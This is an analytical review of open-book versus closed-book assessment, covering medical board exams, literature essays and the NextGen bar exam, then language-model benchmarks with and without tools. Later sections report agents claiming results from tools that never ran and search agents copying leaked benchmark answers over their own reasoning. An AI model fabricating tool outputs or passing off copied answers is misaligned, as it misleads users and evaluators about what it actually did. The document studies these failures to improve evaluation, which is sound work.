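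Both groups answered 128 multiple-choice questions at about a minute each. Davies and colleagues sorted the questions into those that tested only recall and those that required understanding or application. The average score rose from 73.0% in 2019 to 88.7% in 2020 on recall questions, and from 70.4% to 84.4% on the others. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were therefore about 2.9 times as high in 2020 as in 2019 on recall questions, and 2.3 times as high on the others. Davies and colleagues concluded that open resources helped more with recall, as they had predicted.

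In percentage points, however, the gains were similar, at 15.7 and 14.0. Odds rise steeply as scores approach 100%, so they make the gap look wider. The two exams also shared only 16 questions, and nobody supervised the 2020 group. The results support the idea that references help most with recall, but the gain was also large on questions meant to test something other than recall. At the same school, final-year students had the same median mark after a similar change of format, so the effect may depend on the kind of exam.

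### The internal medicine trial

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists in adult medicine, who take further examinations to stay certified. Some physicians complained that a closed-book exam did not resemble their work, in which they look things up every day. *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017) describes a randomized trial of an open-book version.

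Researchers recruited 825 physicians who had passed their board's certification exam or taken its maintenance exam between 2012 and 2015. They randomly assigned each physician to one of four conditions: closed book or open book, with either the usual time or 15 extra minutes. The open-book groups could use UpToDate, an online medical reference. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), everyone took the same 120 questions, in two modules of 60.

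Kuehn (2017), reporting for the medical news service Medscape, gives the time limits as 2 hours and 2 hours 15 minutes. These must be limits for each module, because even the closed-book physicians needed more than two and a half hours for 120 questions at their average pace. Physicians therefore had 120 or 135 seconds per question.

Physicians spent an average of 79.2 seconds per question in the closed-book conditions and 110.3 seconds in the open-book conditions. They consulted UpToDate on 45% of questions. If all the extra time went to these searches, each took a little over a minute.

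Lipner and colleagues also measured item discrimination, which is how well a question separates more able from less able candidates. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that place candidates and questions on the same scale. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A larger a means that the probability rises more sharply with ability.

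Average discrimination was 0.34 in closed-book conditions and 0.39 in open-book conditions, a statistically significant difference. In the formula above, a value of 0.34 gives a candidate one unit above a question's difficulty a 58% chance of answering correctly, and a candidate one unit below it a 42% chance. At 0.39, the chances are about 60% and 40%. Other versions of the model scale the numbers differently, but the improvement is modest in all of them. Kuehn reports that more able physicians seemed to gain more from UpToDate, which makes sense if searching well takes knowledge.

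*Evolving Assessment in Medical Education*, a review article, raises the possibility that open-book exams better distinguish stronger from weaker candidates because their questions demand more reasoning. In the ABIM trial, all four groups had the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain the difference there.

Lipner and colleagues then examined how many underlying abilities, or factors, the answers reflected. They found one strong factor and concluded that the exam measured the same thing with or without UpToDate. ABIM (2017) said the open-book format would probably have little effect on the pass rate. In the same announcement, Lipner said the exam had not become solely a test of information retrieval, which leaves open the possibility that retrieval made some difference.

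The exam did not count towards certification, so the physicians may have tried less hard than usual. It was also shorter than the real one, and UpToDate was the only reference. In a survey afterwards, 87% of respondents said the open-book format reflected how they practise, but only 54% said they had enough time to look things up.

ABIM had a stake in the result. Its foundation paid for the participants' incentives, and ABIM provided staff time. Three of the four authors worked for ABIM, and the fourth, Steven Durning, who had led the 2016 review, consulted for it. In March 2017, several months before the trial was published, ABIM announced that it planned to allow an electronic resource. UpToDate, which supplied the reference for the trial, was a possible vendor. Steven Weinberger, who had received royalties from UpToDate, argued in the accompanying editorial that relevance to a physician's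 practice should matter more than discrimination.

None of this makes the measurements wrong, and random assignment protects the comparison between groups. But the conclusion that the exam still measured the same skill depends more on interpretation, so readers have more reason to examine it.

### The family medicine comparison

The American Board of Family Medicine (ABFM) has data from a much larger open-book programme. Until 2019, family physicians kept their certification by taking a one-day closed-book exam, with 95 minutes for each 75-question section, or about 1.3 minutes per question. The board then introduced an online alternative, in which physicians answer up to 25 questions each quarter until they have completed 300, over as long as four years. They have five minutes per question and may use books, journals and the internet, but not consult other people.

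The board compared the difficulty of 298 questions in the two formats, using responses from 11,497 physicians in the new format and responses to the same questions from the one-day exam. It estimated difficulty with a Rasch model, which is the formula above with the same value of a for every question, so questions in the model differ only in difficulty, b.

Of the 298 questions, 128 (43%) became easier in the new format, 60 (20%) became harder, and 110 (37%) showed no statistically significant change. The correlation between the two sets of difficulty estimates was 0.56, so difficulty in one format accounts for about 31% of the variation in difficulty in the other. More than half of the questions changed in difficulty by over 100 points on a scale from 200 to 800.

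Two physicians on the board's staff reviewed the 188 questions whose difficulty had changed. They judged that for almost all the questions that became easier, candidates could look up or narrow down the answer within two or three minutes, often by typing keywords from the question into a search engine. No single factor explained why the others became harder, but most described complicated patients and required several layers of searching, which is difficult to finish in five minutes.

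It is still surprising that so many questions became harder for people with more time and a search engine. This may be partly because a Rasch model estimates each question's difficulty relative to the others. If looking things up makes most questions easier, the model can estimate physicians' ability as higher than before, and a question they answer no better than before will then appear harder.

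The board acknowledged that the new format may measure how quickly and accurately physicians find information, as well as their medical knowledge and clinical decision-making. It assigns new difficulty values to questions that have changed so that physicians in both formats face the same passing standard.

### Why the two results seem to disagree

ABIM concluded that its exam measured the same skill with or without a reference, whereas the family medicine board found that most questions changed in difficulty. The two investigations differed in almost every important respect.

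| | Internal medicine trial | Family medicine comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 825 volunteers, assigned to conditions at random | 11,497 physicians who chose the new format, compared with those who took the one-day exam |
| Time per question, closed book | 120 or 135 seconds allowed | about 76 seconds allowed |
| Time per question, open book | 120 or 135 seconds allowed | 300 seconds allowed |
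| Material | UpToDate | books, journals and the internet |
| Main statistics | discrimination and number of factors | difficulty of each question |

Physicians in the ABIM trial had the same time limits with and without the book, so the trial isolates the effect of the reference. Family physicians got references and nearly four times as much time, so their board cannot tell how much of the change came from each. Their five-minute limit also gives them a realistic chance of looking up an unfamiliar topic. The ABIM limit was about two minutes, and open-book physicians used most of it.

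The material also differed. UpToDate is a single reference that many internists already use in their work. A web search engine can match the exact wording of a question, and the family medicine reviewers thought an online textbook would usually be slower because it requires more reading. The board's rule therefore made it easier to answer a question by copying its keywords into a search engine.

The researchers also tested different things, so both results could be correct. On an exam with many questions like the warfarin and adrenal examples, most physicians might find the warfarin question harder without references but easier with a search engine. If abler physicians still do better on both questions, a single factor can describe the answers in either format, even though the order of difficulty has reversed. Finding one factor in each format does not show that it is the same ability, and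 Tippets and Michaels's evidence for reading tests aloud had the same weakness. With a search engine, the factor could be a mixture of medical knowledge and skill at searching.

Some of the older difficulty estimates for the family medicine questions were based on thousands of responses and others on a few hundred or fewer. Estimates from few responses are imprecise, which lowers the correlation and makes real changes harder to detect, so the 37% of questions without a significant change may include some that did change. The physicians who chose the new format may also have differed from those who took the one-day exam, although a Rasch model is meant to allow for differences in ability.

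Evidence from another medical exam suggests that time pressure matters even when scores rise. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification* (2018) covers 546 physicians who took a subspecialty exam between 2013 and 2016. Physicians with references averaged 534 and those without averaged 473, after adjustment for their initial certification scores. But those with references were 13.47 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. For some of them, the exam probably also tested how quickly they could work.

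The medical evidence suggests that allowing a single reference under a tight time limit changes an exam's overall ranking of physicians little. Generous time and open web access can change what individual questions measure, particularly when a question's wording supplies the search terms. Comparing each kind of score with something outside the exam, such as the quality of care the physicians provide, would give stronger evidence of what the exam measures.

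### Literature essays with and without the text

In a literature exam, candidates who have the book still have to write the essay. Walland, a researcher at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, studied the English literature IGCSE, which that organisation sets for students of about 16 around the world. Its drama paper has a closed-book version and an open-book version, in which students have an unannotated copy of the play. Both versions use the same essay questions, marking criteria and time per essay.

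Walland compared 17 open-book and 17 closed-book essays, all on why Shakespeare's portrayal of Iago in *Othello* is so fascinating. Four experienced assessors, who did not know which students had the play, counted and rated the references to the text. The open-book essays averaged 5.6 references and the closed-book essays 3.7, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample. The assessors rated the use of the reference as good or excellent in 47% of cases in the open-book essays and 24% in the closed-book essays. The open-book essays also quoted more and paraphrased less.

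These differences had little effect on marks. The open-book sample scored about one mark higher out of 25. Walland also made 17 comparisons of actual exam marks across several countries and questions from 2023 and 2024. The average was higher with the book in nine and without it in eight. After she controlled for earlier attainment, age, gender and school, only five differences were statistically significant. Marks were higher with the book in three comparisons in India and one in Canada, and higher without it in one in Thailand.

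With 17 comparisons, about one would be expected to be significant by chance, so some of these differences may be real. But students were not randomly assigned to the versions, so differences in teaching or preparation could explain the pattern as easily as access to the book. The groups were also often small.

The marking criteria are a better reason to think the two versions measure much the same thing. The assessors told Walland that exact quotation was unnecessary and that what students did with a reference mattered most. Remembering the words of the play is therefore mostly an access skill in this exam. Walland points out that the closed-book version would test memorization more heavily if the criteria rewarded long quotations.

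### Who chooses the book

Walland's assessors also pointed out that students are supposed to have a clean text, but most published editions of Shakespeare contain notes and some include summaries. One assessor was uncomfortable that students with such an edition might have an advantage, but another doubted the notes would help anyone reach the higher marks. Schools also have to pay for clean copies, and if a school cannot afford two copies for each student, students may be unable to annotate the one they study from.

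American engineering examiners have largely removed differences in the reference materials available to candidates. Candidates for a professional engineering licence used to bring their own reference books to the exam, often with tabs marking useful pages. When the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying moved the exam from paper to computer, it replaced those books with a searchable handbook on the screen.

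Under the old rule, candidates brought their own books, so a score partly reflected which books they owned and how well they had organized them. This was defensible, since practising engineers build up and know their own references. But candidates with more money could buy more books, and examiners had to check everything that came into the room. A supplied handbook gives everyone the same material. However, the exam no longer tests the skill of choosing sources, and candidates can guess from the handbook's contents which formulas they may need.

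Candidates given a handbook must still find the right page among hundreds. An examiner can remove nearly all of this searching by attaching only the relevant extract to each question. The family medicine board instead lets physicians search the whole web. In the terms used earlier for AI systems, the attached extract corresponds to the supplied-text condition and the family medicine rule to the search condition. Using a searchable handbook is close to searching a fixed collection.

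### Recall and supplied law in the NextGen bar exam

The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, a new licensing exam for American lawyers developed by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), includes both closed-book questions and questions that provide text to consult. Ten jurisdictions, including states and territories, gave the exam for the first time in July 2026. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 candidates completed it. Another 647 could not take it because of a technical failure at a site in Washington State.

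In an early description, AccessLex (2021), a legal education nonprofit, said the exam would "remain closed book". It asked whether lawyers must memorize rules or need only foundational knowledge and the ability to research the details. NCBE's eventual answer depends on the topic.

NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025) divides the topics within the main legal subjects into two groups. Candidates must know the starred topics from memory, and NCBE provides no legal texts for them. It may test the other topics with or without texts. When it provides no text, candidates need only know enough to recognize that the topic is relevant to the facts. Some questions draw on areas of law that candidates need not have studied, such as trusts and estates, and NCBE supplies the necessary law.

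NCBE's *Content Scope Outlines* (2022), a draft that may differ from the final lists, illustrates the division. It stars the rules on when a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states, but not the rules on where to bring the case. In company law, it stars the doctrine that can make shareholders liable for a company's debts, but not the rules on shareholder meetings. Candidates do not always need to know every detail of a starred topic. For example, they must know the purpose of an early conference between the parties to a lawsuit, but not how many days the parties have to exchange information.

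The exam lasts nine hours. Its 120 standalone multiple-choice questions carry 49% of the score and should take about 1.8 minutes each. Sets of questions based on a shared situation carry 21% and may include extracts from statutes or court opinions. Three longer tasks, about an hour each, carry the remaining 30% and always come with a file of documents and a small library of legal sources. Examinees get more time for these tasks because they must read and compare the sources.

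### From a survey of lawyers to the exam rules

Licensing bodies often base their exams on a practice analysis, a study of what people in the profession do. NCBE ran one in 2019, and its magazine, The Bar Examiner, lists earlier studies from 1982, 1992 and 2012. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* describes the 2019 survey, in which lawyers rated how often newly licensed lawyers performed 179 tasks and how critical each task was. They also rated the importance of 77 areas of knowledge. To keep the survey manageable, each lawyer received one of four versions with only some of the items.

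Of the survey's 14,846 usable responses, 3,153 came from lawyers in their first three years of practice, who rated their own work. The rest came from more experienced lawyers, who rated the work of new lawyers they had known or supervised. The two groups gave similar ratings. Three of the ten most common tasks were kinds of legal research: finding case law, finding statutes and constitutional provisions, and consulting secondary sources such as commentaries.

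As a guide for selecting exam content, NCBE considered a task eligible if at least half of new lawyers performed it, and an area of knowledge eligible if at least half of either group of respondents considered it moderately or highly important. According to NCBE's *Final Report of the Testing Task Force*, these and other checks reduced the tasks to 136 and the areas of knowledge to 25. A panel of 17 practising lawyers then reviewed them, recommended what to include, and considered whether the exam should supply legal texts.

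A separate committee later worked out the details. It chose topics based on how often a new lawyer would meet them, how many kinds of practice they arose in, and how serious it would be for the lawyer to know nothing about them. It decided what a lawyer should recall without research by considering how complex the law was, how quickly the lawyer would have to act, how stable the law was, and how much it varied between states.

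These criteria connect the exam rule to the job. A lawyer who hears an improper question in court has to object immediately, which is a good reason to test the basic rules of evidence from memory. A lawyer preparing for a shareholder meeting usually has time to check how much notice the company must give. If that rule differs between states, memorizing one version could mislead the lawyer.

The survey gives good evidence that research is a large part of a new lawyer's work, which supports testing candidates on unfamiliar legal texts. But respondents rated whether an area of knowledge was important, not whether a lawyer needed to know it from memory. A rule can be essential even if every careful lawyer looks it up. The choice of stars therefore depends mainly on the committee's judgment, informed by the survey.

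The survey was also not a random sample, since no central register of American lawyers exists. Of the 30,970 people who opened it, 11,442 answered nothing after the first screening question. NCBE argues the results are reliable because the respondents resembled the profession in many respects and the findings largely agreed with its 2012 survey and a separate one in California. These comparisons make it less likely that the sample distorted the ratings, though all of the surveys relied on lawyers' accounts of their own or their colleagues' work.

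NCBE also consulted the profession on the draft outlines and received nearly 400 responses. Its treatment of family law has since changed. Through February 2028, every NextGen exam will include family law in questions that test legal skills, and NCBE will supply the law. From July 2028, family law will be one of the main subjects, and candidates will have to study it in advance.

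## Testing language models with and without reference material

NCBE decides topic by topic which law a candidate has to remember. Evaluators of language models usually make that decision for a whole benchmark, either running it closed-book or giving the model documents or a search engine. Web access creates a security problem that exam invigilators rarely face, because a model may come across the test's answers online.

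### What a closed-book score measures

A model can miss a closed-book question because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but cannot recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes these two cases and identifies recall as the bottleneck. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions on each. Two questions test whether the model stored the fact, for example by having it complete a statement. Four ask for the fact outright, in both directions (who wrote a certain book, and which book a certain person wrote), and four are multiple choice. A model that completes the statement but fails the outright question has the fact in its weights but cannot recall it.

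A test of recall needs facts that models had a fair chance to learn. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a closed-book part with 2,104 questions, all with answers confirmed in Wikipedia, which developers can use for training. The questions were also selected to be hard for a group of open-source models, so a score of 60% would not mean that a model knows 60% of what people ask about. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), intended for models without tools, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. In its first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were both newer, so a later model does not necessarily recall more.

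Closed-book questions also test whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. SimpleQA's graders sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Suppose one model attempts all 100 questions and gets 50 right, while another attempts 60 and gets 45 right. The cautious model has fewer correct answers overall, but it is right on 75% of the questions it attempts. SimpleQA combines the overall percentage and the percentage among attempts in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. With c correct answers in a attempts on N questions,

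F = 2c / (N + a)

which gives 0.50 for the model that always answers and 0.56 for the cautious one.

The F-score still leaves some incentive to guess. One more attempt adds 2p to the numerator on average, where p is the chance of being right, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is greater than half the current score, F/2. The cautious model would raise its score by guessing whenever its chance of being right was above 28%. An evaluator who thinks wrong answers do real harm, as in medicine, would need to penalize them more heavily.

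With web access, SimpleQA becomes mostly a test of looking things up. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran it on three Perplexity search agents in mid-2025. An agent is a model that can take several steps, such as searching and opening pages, before it answers. One agent, Sonar Deep Research, more than doubled its accuracy when it could search. The other two answered roughly 93% of the questions correctly, excluding those for which they had found a leaked copy of the test.

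### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, written with contributions from nearly 1,000 experts. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that the organizers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. When they released the exam in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. The selection rule guaranteed low scores for models of that generation, so part of the later rise in scores may come from newer models making different mistakes.

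Some developers now report scores for the same model with and without reference material. The Grok 4 figures below come from *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Those for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, two Chinese models, come from Wizwand's leaderboard *Reasoning & General on HLE*. Those for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests.

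| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 19.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 20.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |

Tools helped all four models, but the sizes of the gains are hard to compare. Anthropic's version with tools included web search, page retrieval and code execution. Its harness also condensed the model's context every 50,000 tokens (word fragments), up to a total of 3 million. This is like giving a candidate a calculator, a library and extra time at once. The 7.9-point gain could come from facts the model looked up, calculations it ran in code, or the extra room to work.

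The scoring rule can also affect how much tools appear to help. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran several models in one shared harness and scored them by pass@4, which normally counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. Tools added only 5.8 points on HLE for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. Seed 2.0 scored 50.2% without them. Repeated attempts raise the closed-book score and leave less for tools to add, which may be one reason the gain for Kimi K2.6 is less than half of what Wizwand lists for its predecessor.

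Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score, 70.0%, among the 16 models on LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* in October 2026. The figure comes from a launch table by the model's developer, Moonshot, and the entry does not list the harness or the evaluator. Readers therefore cannot tell which aids the model had or whether it could reach websites that discuss the exam.

### MedCalc-Bench as a worked example

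MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculation. Each case contains a patient record and a question that one of 55 clinical calculators can answer, such as an equation for kidney function or a points score for the severity of an illness. Answers to equation problems must fall within 5% of the reference value, and points scores must match exactly. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) argues that the benchmark mostly tests memory for formulas and precise arithmetic rather than clinical reasoning.

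One record describes a man of 51 who weighs 49 kg. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The man's level was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit in July and 2.0 mg/dL when he came to the emergency department in August. The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates how fast a man's kidneys clear creatinine:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (89 × 49) / (72 × 2.0) ≈ 30.3 mL per minute

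The model has to recall the equation, extract the right values from the record and do the arithmetic. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, extracted the outpatient value of 1.0, which gives 60.6, twice the reference answer. The benchmark generally requires values from the first emergency or hospital admission, but its standard prompt does not include this rule. A model that reads the record correctly can therefore still extract the wrong value because it does not know the rule.

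Krohn-Grimberghe compared the standard prompt with an "open-book" prompt that added the calculator's formula or scoring table, with definitions and units. A further version also included rules for choosing the right admission and a sequence of steps to follow.

| Model | Cases | Standard prompt | Formula supplied | Formula and guidance supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
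| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

GLM-4.6V still got 198 cases wrong with the guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe gave those cases to a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and other tools, and it solved 140 of them. If it would also have solved every case GLM-4.6V solved, its score would be 94.7%. An audit of the remaining 58 errors attributed 19 to mistakes in the benchmark and 10 to ambiguous cases, and counting those 29 as correct raises the estimate to 97.4%.

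Krohn-Grimberghe uses these figures to attribute about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 to extraction, the part closest to clinical skill.

### How much of MedCalc-Bench is memory

Recall probably matters a great deal for these two models, given the large gains. The division into points is much less certain, and the work is a single-author preprint.

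Both models could run Python, although the prompts did not tell them to, and the two models ran in different harnesses. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V ran code for some of its arithmetic, which would explain why it beat its successor by 16 points on the standard prompt, but the paper does not include a count of how often either model ran code. The supplied specifications came from the benchmark's own Python implementations, and a model that receives a formula as code may be more likely to execute it. If so, some of the gain credited to recall came from better arithmetic.

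The specification may also have helped the model with more than recall. Krohn-Grimberghe describes identifying the relevant calculator as part of the task, and a prompt containing the right specification does this for the model. How much that matters depends on how plainly the question already names the calculator. Even when the name is plain, several calculators have more than one version. A model might correctly remember the 2009 version of an equation for kidney function and lose the mark because the answer key uses the 2021 version. Supplying the formula prevents this error, even though the model's memory was correct.

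The open-book prompt also replaced the instruction to think step by step with instructions to extract each value with its unit and note anything missing. These instructions could improve extraction even without a formula. The extra guidance added only half a point for GLM-4.6V, which suggests that instructions were not the main cause, but nobody tested the new instructions without the formula.

The figure for extraction is the least reliable of the three. It is roughly what remained after GPT-5.2-Thinking had corrected most of the errors. When GLM-4.6V extracted a wrong value and GPT-5.2-Thinking fixed it, the case counted towards the 5 to 13 points for arithmetic. But Krohn-Grimberghe lists extraction failures among the main errors that GLM-4.6V made once it had the formula, so extraction could easily account for more than 5 points of its difficulty.

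Errors in the benchmark further complicate the comparison. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 mistakes in its calculators, including a misspelled label that gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it. Scoring with corrected calculators is sensible, but readers then cannot compare the results directly with other researchers' published scores.

A stronger experiment would test each model with and without the formula, and with and without code, using the same harness and instructions. It would also score the extracted values separately from the final answer, as Krohn-Grimberghe recommends for future versions. The effect of having to recall the formula would probably shrink for better models, as the gain from supplied equations did in EngTrace.

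Physicians look up these formulas, so recalling them is an access skill when the test is meant to support a claim about clinical work. But a developer whose product will answer without reference material has a good reason to run the closed-book version.

### When memory and a tool disagree

A model with a reference has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose a model correctly answers from memory that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and a database then returns 1936. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such conflicts. Each model first answered 542 factual questions without tools, then answered them again with a tool result known to be right or wrong. Because the researchers knew whether the model's first answer and the tool result were correct, they could tell useful trust in the tool from harmful trust. The study covered five small open-weight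 models, and the table gives the range for the four trained to follow instructions.

| Answer from memory | Answer from the tool | Best response | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | keep the answer from memory | kept it in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| wrong | right | follow the tool | followed it in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases |
| wrong | wrong | reject both and report the conflict | repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases |

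The models mostly followed the tool whether or not it was right. This can be a reasonable policy. If a model's memory is right 60% of the time and a tool is right 95% of the time, independently, the tool is the correct one in about 93% of the cases where exactly one is right (0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, against 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03). A sensible candidate would also defer to a reliable handbook, and the models could not know that the experimenters had planted errors.

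Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool results, and none of the responses mentioned that the tool's answer conflicted with the model's earlier answer. This omission is harder to excuse, since the annotators preferred responses that reported a disagreement, and users presumably would too.

Telling models to be careful helped in some ways and hurt in others. When Varlamov and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge which source was more likely to be correct, it kept its correct answers 32 percentage points more often. But it followed correct tools 9 points less often, and it declined to answer 54 points less often when a tool returned an error message. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own answer was also wrong, showing it a wrong value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result made it 35 points less likely to repeat that value. A test that supplies text may therefore underestimate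 how readily a model relies on its tools.

These rates apply to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to give a best guess even when unsure. In a single test, a 70-billion-parameter model kept its correct answers 21% of the time, somewhat more often than the small models, but Varlamov and colleagues tested no proprietary system. *LiveBrowseComp* found a related weakness in larger models when they searched. It used a version of BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, with a fixed document collection. It removed every document that supported the right answer and left irrelevant or misleading ones. Across six models, the average score fell from 26.1% with no tools to 6.2% with search over the remaining documents. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

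No real library is this unhelpful, so we can infer little about ordinary searching from the size of the drop. But the drop confirms that a tool can lower a score, because the models could have ignored the documents and given the answers they already had. Search results on the open web can mislead too. In *SealQA*, a benchmark for models with search, noisy results confused even advanced reasoning models, and GPT-5 with tools scored at most 43.2% on one set of questions. Giving it more time to reason did not reliably help.

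### Results from tools that never ran

A model with tools may also claim to have used one when it has not. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Because the tools always return the same result for the same request, Gurram could recompute the correct results and compare them with the logs. Depending on the agent, 0% to 42.5% of runs reported results without any tool having been run. GPT-4o never did this in 50 runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 38.5% of 200 runs. The true rates are probably higher, because the fixed rule used to detect these cases missed about a third of those that another language model flagged.

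The harness caused much of the problem. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and it accepted the answer without running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model obtained no tool output. Qwen2.5-14B requested tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of the models in this harness. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and this version of the preprint withdraws several claims from earlier versions.

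Checking only the final answer can hide such behaviour. A simple text-matching method scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 63.4% on 306 runs because its answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked which tools had run and whether the reported values came from them, the score was 5.6%. In another experiment, Gurram changed one detail of an agent's first request, such as replacing London with Manchester, and the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The agents rarely retried after receiving a result for the wrong place.

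An evaluator who reports a language model's score "with tools" needs to check that the model used them, since it may have answered some questions from memory and presented the answers as search results. Examiners who allow calculators normally do not need to check this.

### Google-proof questions

Before search agents were common, benchmark designers used people with web access to find out whether a question needed expertise. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, described in its title as "Google-proof". Experts in the subject answered about 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields, with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average, answered about 34% correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

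The non-experts failed even though they could search, which showed that looking things up was not enough for a person without training in the field. Their failure could not show that the questions would stay difficult for a model trained on much of the literature. By late 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% without tools on GPQA's most carefully checked subset, which left little room to distinguish between them. Han and colleagues found that Perplexity's agents scored about the same on GPQA with or without search.

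A model can easily answer some questions by searching for their text, even when searching for the science wouldn't help. Once a benchmark and its answers are on the web, copies tend to spread to other sites. The kind of keyword search that helped family physicians may therefore lead to the benchmark question itself.

### How often agents find the answers

Han and colleagues measured search-time contamination, in which an agent searching the web retrieves a copy of the test it is taking. Perplexity's three agents retrieved copies from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In some logs, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and gave that instead.

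The agents did better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the others, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. Those questions may simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leaked copies added only about half a point to the total HLE score (0.034 × 15). Top models on a leaderboard may be only a point or two apart, so even half a point could matter. The method also counts only copies on Hugging Face, not those in papers, blogs and forums. The Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read its previews.

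Wang and colleagues looked for leaked benchmark material on the wider web, using six medical benchmarks and mainly one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. They distinguished search results that point to the benchmark, pages with the question or its source but not the answer, and pages with both question and answer. Only pages with the answer consistently helped. On MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, the agent's current answer was right in 8% of cases when the agent reached such a page and in 90% one step later. The first figure is low partly because the study counted an agent with no answer yet as wrong.

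The rate of answer leaks varied widely between benchmarks. The agent found both the question and its answer for about 24% of MedMCQA questions, but for only 3 of 149 HLE questions (2%). MedMCQA is an older set of questions from Indian entrance exams, and many websites reproduce them.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on the HLE questions. That figure appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But if the agent found answers to only 3 questions, they added at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap must come from leaks the detector missed or from differences in difficulty between the two groups of questions. Rerunning the same questions with the leaks blocked, as Han and colleagues did, measures the effect better.

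Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Leaks could hardly raise a 97% score, but they make the 99% useless as evidence of research skill, because nobody can tell how many answers the agent would have found by consulting medical sources. Step Deep Research had a leak rate of 9%, so the risk also depends on the search engine an agent uses.

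### Blocked sites, fixed collections and fresh questions

Blocking known sources of answers is the remedy closest to an exam hall's security rules. For HLE, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam in both search results and page retrieval. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. The review matters because a blocklist covers only sites that someone has thought of. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that took an answer from Chegg, a study-help website, which blocking Hugging Face would not have prevented. Outside researchers can repeat such a review only if developers release full search logs, but many commercial agents provide little more than a summary and a list of links.

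An evaluator can also exclude pages published after the benchmark. Han and colleagues restricted the agents to pages dated at least a day before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with ordinary search but well above those without search, which suggests that most of the benefit of searching was legitimate. But the filter relied on each page's recorded date, so pages without one could get past it.

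A fixed collection of documents gives the evaluator more control. Chen (2026) describes BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with its own collection, and argues that comparisons on the live web are unfair because the web's contents change and companies do not disclose how their search engines rank results. With a fixed collection, every model searches the same material, much as every engineering candidate now searches the same handbook. However, the test then provides less information about how a model copes with the open web.

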